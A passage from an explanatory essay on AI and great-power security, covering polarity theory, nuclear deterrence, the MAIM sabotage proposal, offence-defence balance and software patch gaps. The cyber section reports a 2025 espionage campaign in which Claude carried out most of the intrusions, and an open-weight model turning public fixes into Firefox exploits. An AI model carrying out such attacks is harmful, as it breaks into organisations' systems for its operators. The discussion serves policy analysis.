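More data of the same kind may not solve it either. Measuring polarity every five years from 1815 to 1965 gives 31 readings, but they are not independent, because the great powers of 1825 were much the same as those of 1820. The two world wars also account for a large share of the fighting. There has been only one contest between two nuclear superpowers and one period of American dominance, and anything else distinctive about those decades could explain what happened in them.

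### Is AI in late 2026 bipolar?

In late 2026, the number of major powers depends on what one measures. In computing hardware, the world looks closer to unipolar than bipolar. The United States and China together have received about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022, which is bipolar by Wayman's cutoff, but the United States has about seven times China's share and would pass the cutoff alone.

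The distribution of AI models looks more bipolar. Chinese models are only months behind American ones and no third country is close to either, though experts are divided on whether that will last. These comparisons don't measure the overall distribution of power. Russia, for example, has no frontier model, but its very large nuclear arsenal makes it more dangerous to attack than many countries with better AI.

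Waltz thought bipolarity was safe because superpowers don't depend on their allies. Even if two states dominate AI, that condition may not hold. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use, and those factories need machines from a Dutch company. The United States therefore has more at stake in Taiwan than Waltz thought a superpower would have in any small partner. This makes it harder for the United States to stay out of a war there, much as Germany felt unable to abandon Austria-Hungary. The dependence would weaken if enough chip production moved to the United States.

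Wayman's distinction is a reason to watch whether countries sort themselves into American and Chinese camps, as well as how far ahead the two leaders are. Many countries now use AI from both, which gives them some of the cross-cutting ties that Deutsch and Singer valued. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, expected that American allies in Asia would find it harder to avoid choosing sides as the rivalry grew. Pressure to use only one side's chips and models would have the same effect. But the American order of June 2026 gave even allies a reason to keep a second supplier.

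Monteiro's argument would become more relevant if the United States pulled far ahead in AI. A government that rejected American conditions for using the best AI would then have no comparable supplier. For now, such a government can download a Chinese model, so it is less isolated than the weak states Monteiro had in mind.

### Can the theory cover hundreds of unlike actors?

Theories of polarity are little help in understanding a world where hundreds of dissimilar actors have AI. Great powers are comparable because they all have armies, territory and economies, and they can combine their strength against a state that becomes too powerful. A software company, a drug cartel and a lone hacker have little they could usefully combine.

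Governments also lose the advantage Waltz saw in having only one rival to watch. A government can follow another superpower's forces and question its diplomats, but it can't give the same attention to thousands of small groups, most of which will never attack anyone. This divided attention helps a small group that plans a surprise attack. Deutsch and Singer thought divided attention was calming because an arms race takes two attentive rivals, but a surprise attack doesn't require the victim's attention.

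The number of actors then matters more when the harm from each conflict spreads further. In the example with 100 actors and danger that falls with attention, the world has 50 wars a century, but each actor fights only one. If a war harms only the two sides, an actor is no worse off than it would be with a single rival. But if each war could release a virus that spreads everywhere, every actor would be exposed to the danger from all 50.

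The number of actors may therefore matter less than what each can do. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) described a similar disagreement over nuclear weapons. Traditional balance-of-power theorists generally thought that more powers made the world more stable, while arms control theorists generally thought that each new nuclear power threatened stability. Deutsch and Singer's argument had not considered radical changes in weapons.

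## Does nuclear deterrence still hold when AI spreads?

The spread of AI probably won't make it safe to invade a country with a large, well-hidden nuclear arsenal. An attacker would have to destroy almost every warhead at once, and the defender has many ways to prevent that. Step 4 of the argument says that competition among many actors is unstable or violent, and this is a serious objection to it, at least for war between the major powers. But nuclear deterrence gives less protection to states with small arsenals and none to states without one. It also does little to stop sabotage, and it could fail if leaders wrongly believed that AI had made a first strike possible.

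### More caution or more accidents?

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz proposed that more nuclear states might make the world more peaceful. Before a conventional war, leaders can hope to win with bearable losses, and they often misjudge their chances. Against a nuclear opponent, even a small chance of retaliation means they might lose whole cities, so they can see that attacking is unwise without accurately estimating the balance of forces. Waltz thought a few warheads that could survive an attack were enough to deter one. However, he thought nuclear weapons should spread gradually rather than rapidly.

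Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, objected that the large organisations that handle nuclear weapons have accidents, follow routines blindly and hide their mistakes. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes one night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a guard at an air defence centre in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm then rang at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

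Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed it. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and both sides of the debate find support in the history since then. In 1969 the Soviet Union and China fought on their border, and in 1999 India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Both conflicts stayed limited, as Waltz would expect. But Pakistan's army started the Kargil fighting a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, perhaps because it thought those weapons would protect it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and much depended on the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who correctly judged it a false alarm.

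The absence of nuclear war so far can't settle the argument. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, there would have been a 46% chance of avoiding it for the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that matter for deterrence:

- People can copy a model for almost nothing, while every warhead needs its own uranium or plutonium.
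- Governments can hide the abilities of their AI more easily than they can hide missiles.
- Businesses and armies use the same AI. As Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's other forces, but inspecting its AI could expose both commercial and military secrets.
- AI improves from month to month, so an accurate assessment of a rival soon goes out of date. A warhead from the 1980s is still a reliable threat.

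Waltz's argument doesn't carry over to AI because it depends on everyone knowing what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what a rival's AI could do. AI is also spreading at a pace closer to the rapid spread Waltz warned against. Today's nine nuclear states took 61 years, from 1945 to 2006, to test or acquire the bomb, while open-weight models follow frontier models within months. Sagan's argument applies more easily, since many more organisations will use AI than ever handled nuclear weapons, and most have less experience of dangerous technology.

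AI thus seems unlikely to create a new balance of terror, but it might weaken the existing one by helping a state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons or shoot them down.

### Fearon's case that deterrence survives

In his chapter of the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI, and even superintelligence, will not enable one state to invade another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state could use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. For the same reason, an AI-driven economic boom or a swarm of excellent drones would not make it safe to march on a nuclear power's capital.

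An attacker could escape this danger only with a first strike that destroyed the other side's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, lorry-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. AI could simulate the attack, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether the results were right.

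The defender also has many ways to make the task harder:

- It can build decoys. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to tell real weapons from false ones may be beyond any computer.
- It can choose at random. If a commander decides by tossing a coin in a private room where to move a missile, no amount of intelligence can predict the result beforehand.
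- It can isolate its command systems from outside networks, and use printed code tables for the messages it must send by radio. Even a successful cyberattack might disable the weapons only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy them.
- It can deliver warheads by other means. If missile defences improved greatly, a state could smuggle small bombs into enemy territory or use underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

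Fearon admits that an AI able to control the minds of generals or national leaders would defeat these measures, but a world with such an AI would have worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence. He also leaves open the possibility that nuclear powers could fight. He compares conventional war to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome may outbid a stronger one. The danger of war is therefore greatest where both sides care intensely, as they do over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

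Fearon rightly cites Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 as evidence that a determined state can smuggle weapons deep into enemy territory. But the attack also shows the limits of his argument, because the drones hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. A nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion without deterring every attack, even one on part of the arsenal.

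Fearon's argument also doesn't cover the more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons. If AI made conventional armies much stronger, some of these countries would have a new reason to build the bomb. He is more worried that AI could give non-state actors weapons of mass destruction, since there may be no obvious target to threaten with retaliation.

### How many warheads would survive?

A simple calculation shows why a first strike is so hard. Suppose a state has *n* warheads and an attacker destroys each with probability *q*. If the outcome for each warhead is independent of the others, then:

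average number of survivors = *n*(1 − *q*)

chance that none survives = *q*ⁿ

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads would leave two intact on average and have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% per warhead.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance that none of 200 survives | Chance that none of 50 survives |
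|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost 0% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 95% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

The last column is a problem for Fearon's favourite example, North Korea, which has roughly 50 warheads by outside estimates. An attacker with a 99% success rate per warhead would probably destroy the whole arsenal, but would still run a 39% risk of retaliation. Better AI would therefore threaten the smallest nuclear powers first and give them a strong reason to build more warheads. Fearon acknowledges that such arms racing could bring its own dangers.

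Missile defence would also help an attacker. If the attacker destroyed 99% of the warheads on the ground and shot down 90% of the rest in flight, only one in 1,000 would get through. With 200 warheads, the chance that none got through would rise from 13% without missile defence to 82% with it. Fearon mostly treats first strikes and defences as separate problems, but a government might hope to combine two imperfect systems. It would still accept an 18% chance of losing at least one city, and smuggled bombs would bypass the missile defence.

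The assumption most likely to be wrong is that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose all 200 warheads depend on one command network, and a cyberattack has a 99% chance of permanently disabling it. The average number of survivors is still two, but the attacker now has a 99% chance of disabling every warhead and a 1% chance of facing all 200. Isolated systems and varied means of delivery are so important because they stop a single weakness from disabling the whole arsenal.

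What success rate would tempt a government to attack? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AGI race, gives the break-even point for a nuclear first strike as:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *V*\* is how much victory must be worth to justify the strike, *π* is the chance that the strike works, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of the attack itself. If *I* is small, a 13% chance of success means that victory must be worth about six and a half times the damage from retaliation. At 90%, it must be worth only about a ninth of that damage. Retaliation could destroy several cities, so even a ninth is enormous, but an ambitious or frightened leader might value victory that much.

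The paper argues that the race to AGI has no equivalent of a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the winner's dominance would extend to nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the loser keeps its nuclear weapons and can still retaliate.

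In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence. They reason that if superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If it could not, winning the race would bring no decisive military advantage, and much of the reason for racing would disappear.

### What if leaders believe otherwise?

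Even if Fearon is right about the technology, he may be wrong about the danger. In another chapter of the collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on its actual capabilities. If a government believes its rival will soon be able to destroy 99.95% of its warheads, it may attack the rival's AI laboratories or data centres, even if the true figure would be far lower. Mueller cites Japan, which went to war in 1941, with disastrous results, because its leaders thought peace would be worse.

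Mueller doesn't expect this to happen easily. Leaders are usually reluctant to take large risks knowingly, and the harm a war between great powers would do is obvious. China might also be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. He worries more about small, secret attacks, such as sabotage or assassination, which seem to take few resources and be easy to deny but could escalate. The United States could reduce the danger by not exaggerating the military value of AGI, but companies looking for investors have an incentive to exaggerate it.

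Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were still learning what to expect from each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore prefers fast, visible progress to a long period of uncertainty. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise, which might prevent misunderstandings.

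Her conclusion depends on rivals knowing roughly how capable each other's systems are. That is doubtful, because a government that believes it is ahead may prefer secrecy. Without that knowledge, fast progress would leave states facing the uncertainty Kreps fears with less time to resolve it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the speed of the race is itself dangerous because it rewards those who neglect safety and security.

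Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, is also more pessimistic than Fearon about the technology. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he expects danger to grow over the next 15 years whatever policies governments choose, partly because AI can help track targets that survive by moving or hiding, such as submarines and many missiles. A second strike often depends on these weapons. He compares this tracking to car insurers' phone apps, which let an insurer combine location, speed and habits to work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

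One weakness of the comparison is that drivers install the app willingly, and missile crews would not. But Bracken also mentions hacked phones, and soldiers can be careless. Sagan's work on organisations suggests that a force that is well hidden in theory may be easier to find in practice. Tracking most launchers would still not be enough for a successful first strike, as the table shows. Bracken also says that technological advantages rarely last, because rivals copy them or find ways to counter them. That supports Fearon's view over the long run, but the period before rivals respond could be dangerous.

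### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose a form of deterrence aimed at AI projects, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Leading states that expect this have little reason to try.

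The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival might begin by spying on a training run and secretly interfering with it, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally to wider hostilities. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid needless attacks. It presents MAIM partly as a description of what states will do anyway and partly as advice on how to make it less dangerous.

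A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while a state practising MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme by force. It therefore considers it a mistake to reject MAIM merely because it lacks a secure second strike.

### Red lines, visibility and escalation

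Critics point out that states can't easily agree on what should trigger sabotage. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks suggests a red line at the point where thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, replies in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI's share of research will grow gradually and that waiting until then leaves little room for error.

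Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid to test that limit. Early, limited sabotage would also show a rival that it was approaching the limit. This answer is reasonable if the rival recognises the sabotage as a warning, but the signal fails if the rival mistakes it for a technical fault or the start of a war.

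Deterrence also requires states to see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes two errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new training method and do nothing. The second error is plausible because DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively little hardware. Spying to prevent such surprises could also raise tensions, since a spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

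Hendrycks and Khoja think an AI-driven research explosion would take months or years, which would leave time to notice and respond. They also expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections. MIRI finds the argument about inspections circular, because a state needs information about a project before it can credibly threaten to sabotage it, but under MAIM it would get much of that information by making the threat.

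Even well-aimed sabotage may only cause delay. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy and move work to other buildings. MIRI also reports that players in war games about superintelligence often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a delay is still useful, and that a rival that spends heavily to protect its project has less money for research and reveals its intentions.

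The most serious objection, which Wildeford and Delaney raise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that a state could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. If only threats of minor sabotage are believable, they may not stop a project that a government thinks its survival depends on.

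In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr recalls warning with two RAND colleagues, including Mueller, that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that the Cold War was stable because neither superpower could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to do so. He proposes making AI systems harder to disable instead, as do Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. This conflicts with MAIM, because rivals can't threaten a data centre that is well protected against attack.

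Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is largely true of secret projects and mistaken fears, but less true of the advice to keep AI projects vulnerable, which could make an attack more tempting. The balance also may not last, because better security could make secret sabotage impossible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

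In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds, though the figures are only one researcher's judgement.

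American policy doesn't yet follow MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap. It recommends threatening sanctions and other penalties against states that steal or sabotage American AI. That would protect American projects from the interference that MAIM relies on.

### Could MAIM work with many actors?

More participants would make the threat of sabotage stronger but mistakes more likely. A state that might persuade China to leave its project alone would also have to persuade Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it has less hope of catching up. Suppose each government has a 2% chance a year of mistaking any one rival's harmless project for a bid for dominance, and these errors are independent. If only the United States and China have large projects and watch each other, the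 chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 4%. If all nine nuclear states watch those two projects, it rises to 28%. If all nine have projects and watch one another, it reaches 77%.

Each additional participant would also be another suspect after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, so Russia might damage an American project and leave evidence pointing to China. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who attacked, because the attack stops the project either way. But the victim may still retaliate, and with more suspects it is more likely to target the wrong one.

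MAIM also requires a target to sabotage. Training a frontier model still takes enormous data centres, which rivals can find and damage, so MAIM suits a world where only a few states or companies can build such models. If thousands of groups already have copies of a dangerous model, destroying the data centre that trained it won't remove the copies. A small group running its copy on rented machines is also much harder to find than a national project, and it may have no data centre of its own to threaten.

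## Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

When threats of retaliation or sabotage don't stop an attacker, the victim has to rely on its defences. AI doesn't favour attackers or defenders in general. In software, it helps organisations that can find and repair flaws quickly, but exposes those that are slow to install repairs. Cheap drones make it harder to advance on a battlefield but easier to hit distant targets. Defenders seem worst off in biology, because a disease can spread around the world in the months it takes to make a vaccine. Step 4 of the argument, that competition among many actors is unstable or violent, is therefore more convincing for some weapons and victims than for others.

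### Jervis's four cases

The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Jervis, whose work on the security dilemma made the idea central, split it into two questions. One is whether a dollar of defence offsets more or less than a dollar of offence, which mainly affects arms races. The other is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, which mainly affects crises.

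Suppose A buys $100 million of weapons that could attack B, and B can restore its safety for $50 million. If B's purchase worries A in turn, A can offset it for $25 million. As long as each response costs half as much as the purchase before it, the two sides will never spend more than $200 million in total. But if each response costs one and a half times as much, B spends $150 million, A then spends $225 million, and their spending has no limit.

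Jervis also asked whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A fortress can't march, so a state that builds one alarms its neighbours less than a state that builds tanks. His nuclear example was the submarine-launched missile of the 1970s, which was probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and no use against other submarines. Each superpower could build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Together, the two variables give four cases:

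| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety behave like aggressors. | The security dilemma remains, but all states can often be fairly safe at once. |
| **States can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

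Jervis thought most of history resembled the top right case, since attacking is usually harder than defending but armies can do both. European states before 1914 behaved as if they were in the top left case, because their leaders wrongly believed attackers had a large advantage.

AI mostly belongs in the top row, because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for a company that wants to repair them can find the same flaws for a spy, and a rival can't tell from a photograph of a data centre which use the model is serving. The danger AI creates therefore depends heavily on whether it favours attackers or defenders.

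### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics have long complained that scholars don't agree on what the balance between attack and defence is and can't measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This definition is clear enough for an invasion, but it doesn't fit a hacker stealing a company's files, because the hacker takes no territory.

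In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) asks whether there is a meaningful balance between offence and defence, and notes that policy debates about cyber weapons and East Asia already assume there is. The doubt is reasonable, because the same weapon can help an attacker in one place and a defender in another. It is safer to ask whether AI favours the attacker in a particular kind of attack on a particular kind of target.

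Even a perfect measurement of the balance between attack and defence might not show how much harm to expect. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and their wars are large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and do little damage. That last result may hold for a contest over territory, but it offers little reassurance if the weapon is a contagious disease.

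### When more effort helps defenders

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. This is a useful way to think about AI, since AI can multiply the work both sides already do. In the paper's models of invasions and of hacking, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

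A border with ten crossing points, each with room for one division, illustrates their model of an invasion. To break through at a point, the attacker loses twice the strength that the defender has there. If both sides have one division, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it has to spread its division over all ten points. The attacker masses at one point and gets 0.8 of a division through. With two divisions each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender has half a division at every point and nothing gets through.

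France's Maginot Line, the chain of fortifications on its eastern border, did not cover the border with Belgium, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

Their other model concerns *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about but the people who make and use the software do not. If a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds each with probability *a*, and the defender finds each with probability *d*, then on average:

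zero-days = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose an attacker and a defender search a program with 100 flaws, equally well and independently. If each has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker finds ten on average, and nine of those are zero-days, meaning the defender has missed them. The number of zero-days rises to 25 when the chance is 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and 1 at 99%. It rises at first because two sides that find little rarely find the same flaws, and it falls later because the defender finds nearly everything the attacker does.

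When both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker holds an average of one zero-day. The defender is still at risk, because the attacker has about a 63% chance of holding at least one, and one may be enough. That chance falls below 10% only when both sides find 99.9% of the flaws.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other. But if they use similar AI models, they may well find the same flaws, which helps a defender that searches first. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But companies now use AI to write a great deal of new code, so the number of flaws may grow even as defenders find and fix the old ones.

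### Why slow repairs change the result

The most important assumption is that a defender who finds a flaw has dealt with it. In reality, the software's maker has to write and test a repair, or patch, and then millions of people and organisations have to install it. If a typical computer has only a share *f* of the patches it should have, the formula becomes:

flaws open to attack = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d* × *f*)

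The table applies this to the same 100 flaws:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Open flaws if users install every patch | If they install 90% | If they install half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.8 | 50 |

If users install 90% of patches, AI that is better at finding software flaws eventually helps them, but much less than it should. If they install half or fewer, it never helps them, and each improvement in AI gives attackers more flaws to use.

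The formula still favours defenders too much, because attackers can study a published patch to learn which flaw it repairs. Suppose the defender finds 99 flaws and publishes patches for all of them. An attacker who couldn't find any flaws alone would then know of all 99, and about ten would still be open on a computer with 90% of the patches installed.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how much this matters in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, part of an Epoch AI report on the *patch gap*. This is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. The researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only information that an outsider would have had at the time. It successfully attacked all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing,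 although the researchers had already spent heavily on preparing the tests. Firefox ships updates every week, so an attacker this fast would have days to use an exploit before the next update.

The same model failed against Google's Chrome browser, although the researchers spent about $100,000 trying. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better model or better instructions might succeed. They make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. Their tests did help one defender, because they told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about a flaw that Mozilla had not made public, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27.

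Real attackers can be faster. In September 2026 they began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and manage code, one day after its disclosure, as Arghire reported in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (2026). Even skilled users can think they have installed a repair when they haven't. The makers of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, upgraded GitLab on their own server, but discovered after an attempted attack that the upgrade had not repaired a flaw in another piece of the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

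### The cyber evidence of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had used its Claude model, and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the campaign targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some break-ins succeeded before Anthropic banned the accounts.

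The campaign is good evidence that AI saves attackers labour, but weaker evidence that it gives anyone new power, since China already had many capable hackers. Anthropic could cut the group off only because the group was using Anthropic's service, but open-weight models now reach similar cyber skills within months.

Defenders have gained a lot too. After Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, according to index.vn's *Anthropic's Mythos AI patches 271 security vulnerabilities in Firefox*. In October 2026 Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 flaws in one round of updates. In *CTO at NCSC Summary*, Ollie Whitehouse (2026), the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this a benefit that "mature vendors" and their customers are getting from a forced correction. Less mature vendors and their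 customers may not benefit as much.

That month also brought so many serious disclosures that people began to call it "Black October". Researchers using AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. *'Black October' Alert* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that emergency repairs, government warnings and temporary website outages followed. Attackers were exploiting the flaws by October 23, according to *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026). *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of the week, lists eight sets of problems, including one that arose because somebody posted details of Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

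A wave of disclosures could mean that either side is gaining. Each one means that a defender now knows about a flaw, but it also starts a race to install the repair. In the 100-flaw example, attackers gain as the share of flaws each side finds rises from 10% to 50%, and defenders gain as it rises from 50% to 90%. Both sides find more flaws in either case, so a count of disclosures can't show which is happening. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* argues that a serious flaw isn't urgent for every organisation. The PHP flaws deserved attention, but an organisation that treats every warning as an emergency can't decide what to repair first. The number of successful attacks and the damage they did would be better evidence, though victims of espionage may not know about it for years.

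Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been available for over a month without much visible change. A few weeks later, on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous. He gave more credit to people who had warned of a new period of instability, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly change in how the whole industry handles software.

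Lambert is right that disaster did not follow immediately. A working attack is only one step towards real harm, as he points out, and most of the chaos so far has affected companies that run large digital services. But a month or two is a short time to judge by, because criminals need time to build a business around a new tool, and the patch gap matters most for organisations that take years to replace old software.

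On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used to secure the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are as old as the cryptography itself, according to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, links the findings to a warning that the US National Security Agency had issued three days earlier.

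This looks like a success for defence, because the companies that found the weaknesses wanted them repaired and kept the details secret. Newer standards that don't share the weaknesses already exist. They were designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. But installing them is an enormous job. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years on it and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and expertise may need much longer, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

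The discovery also fits the top row of Jervis's table. A government that learns of such a weakness early can use it to protect its own systems, to read other countries' messages, or both. Other governments cannot easily tell which it has chosen.

### Drones, disease and persuasion

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why extra investment eventually helps the defender in some kinds of conflict. The defender must be able to stop an attack at any point it fully covers, and it must be possible to cover every point. How far defenders can do this differs a great deal between domains:

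| Domain | Can the defender close every gap? | What takes the most time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nearly, if few new flaws appear | Installing repairs |
| Missiles | Probably not | Building interceptors |
| Drones | Perhaps, around a small area | Building cheap defences in large numbers |
| Disease | Only partly | Testing, making and distributing vaccines |
| Persuasion | No, though identity checks can stop some fraud | Building trust |

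Missile defence is difficult because interceptors sometimes miss. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. If the enemy fires 100 missiles, ten get through on average, and the ship may not survive ten hits. The defender can't solve this by firing a huge number of interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way.

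Garfinkel and Dafoe thought drones might be different, because defensive drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several enemies in turn. A large enough swarm might then cover every approach. They called this plausible but far from certain, and in 2019 they considered attacks by large swarms speculative.

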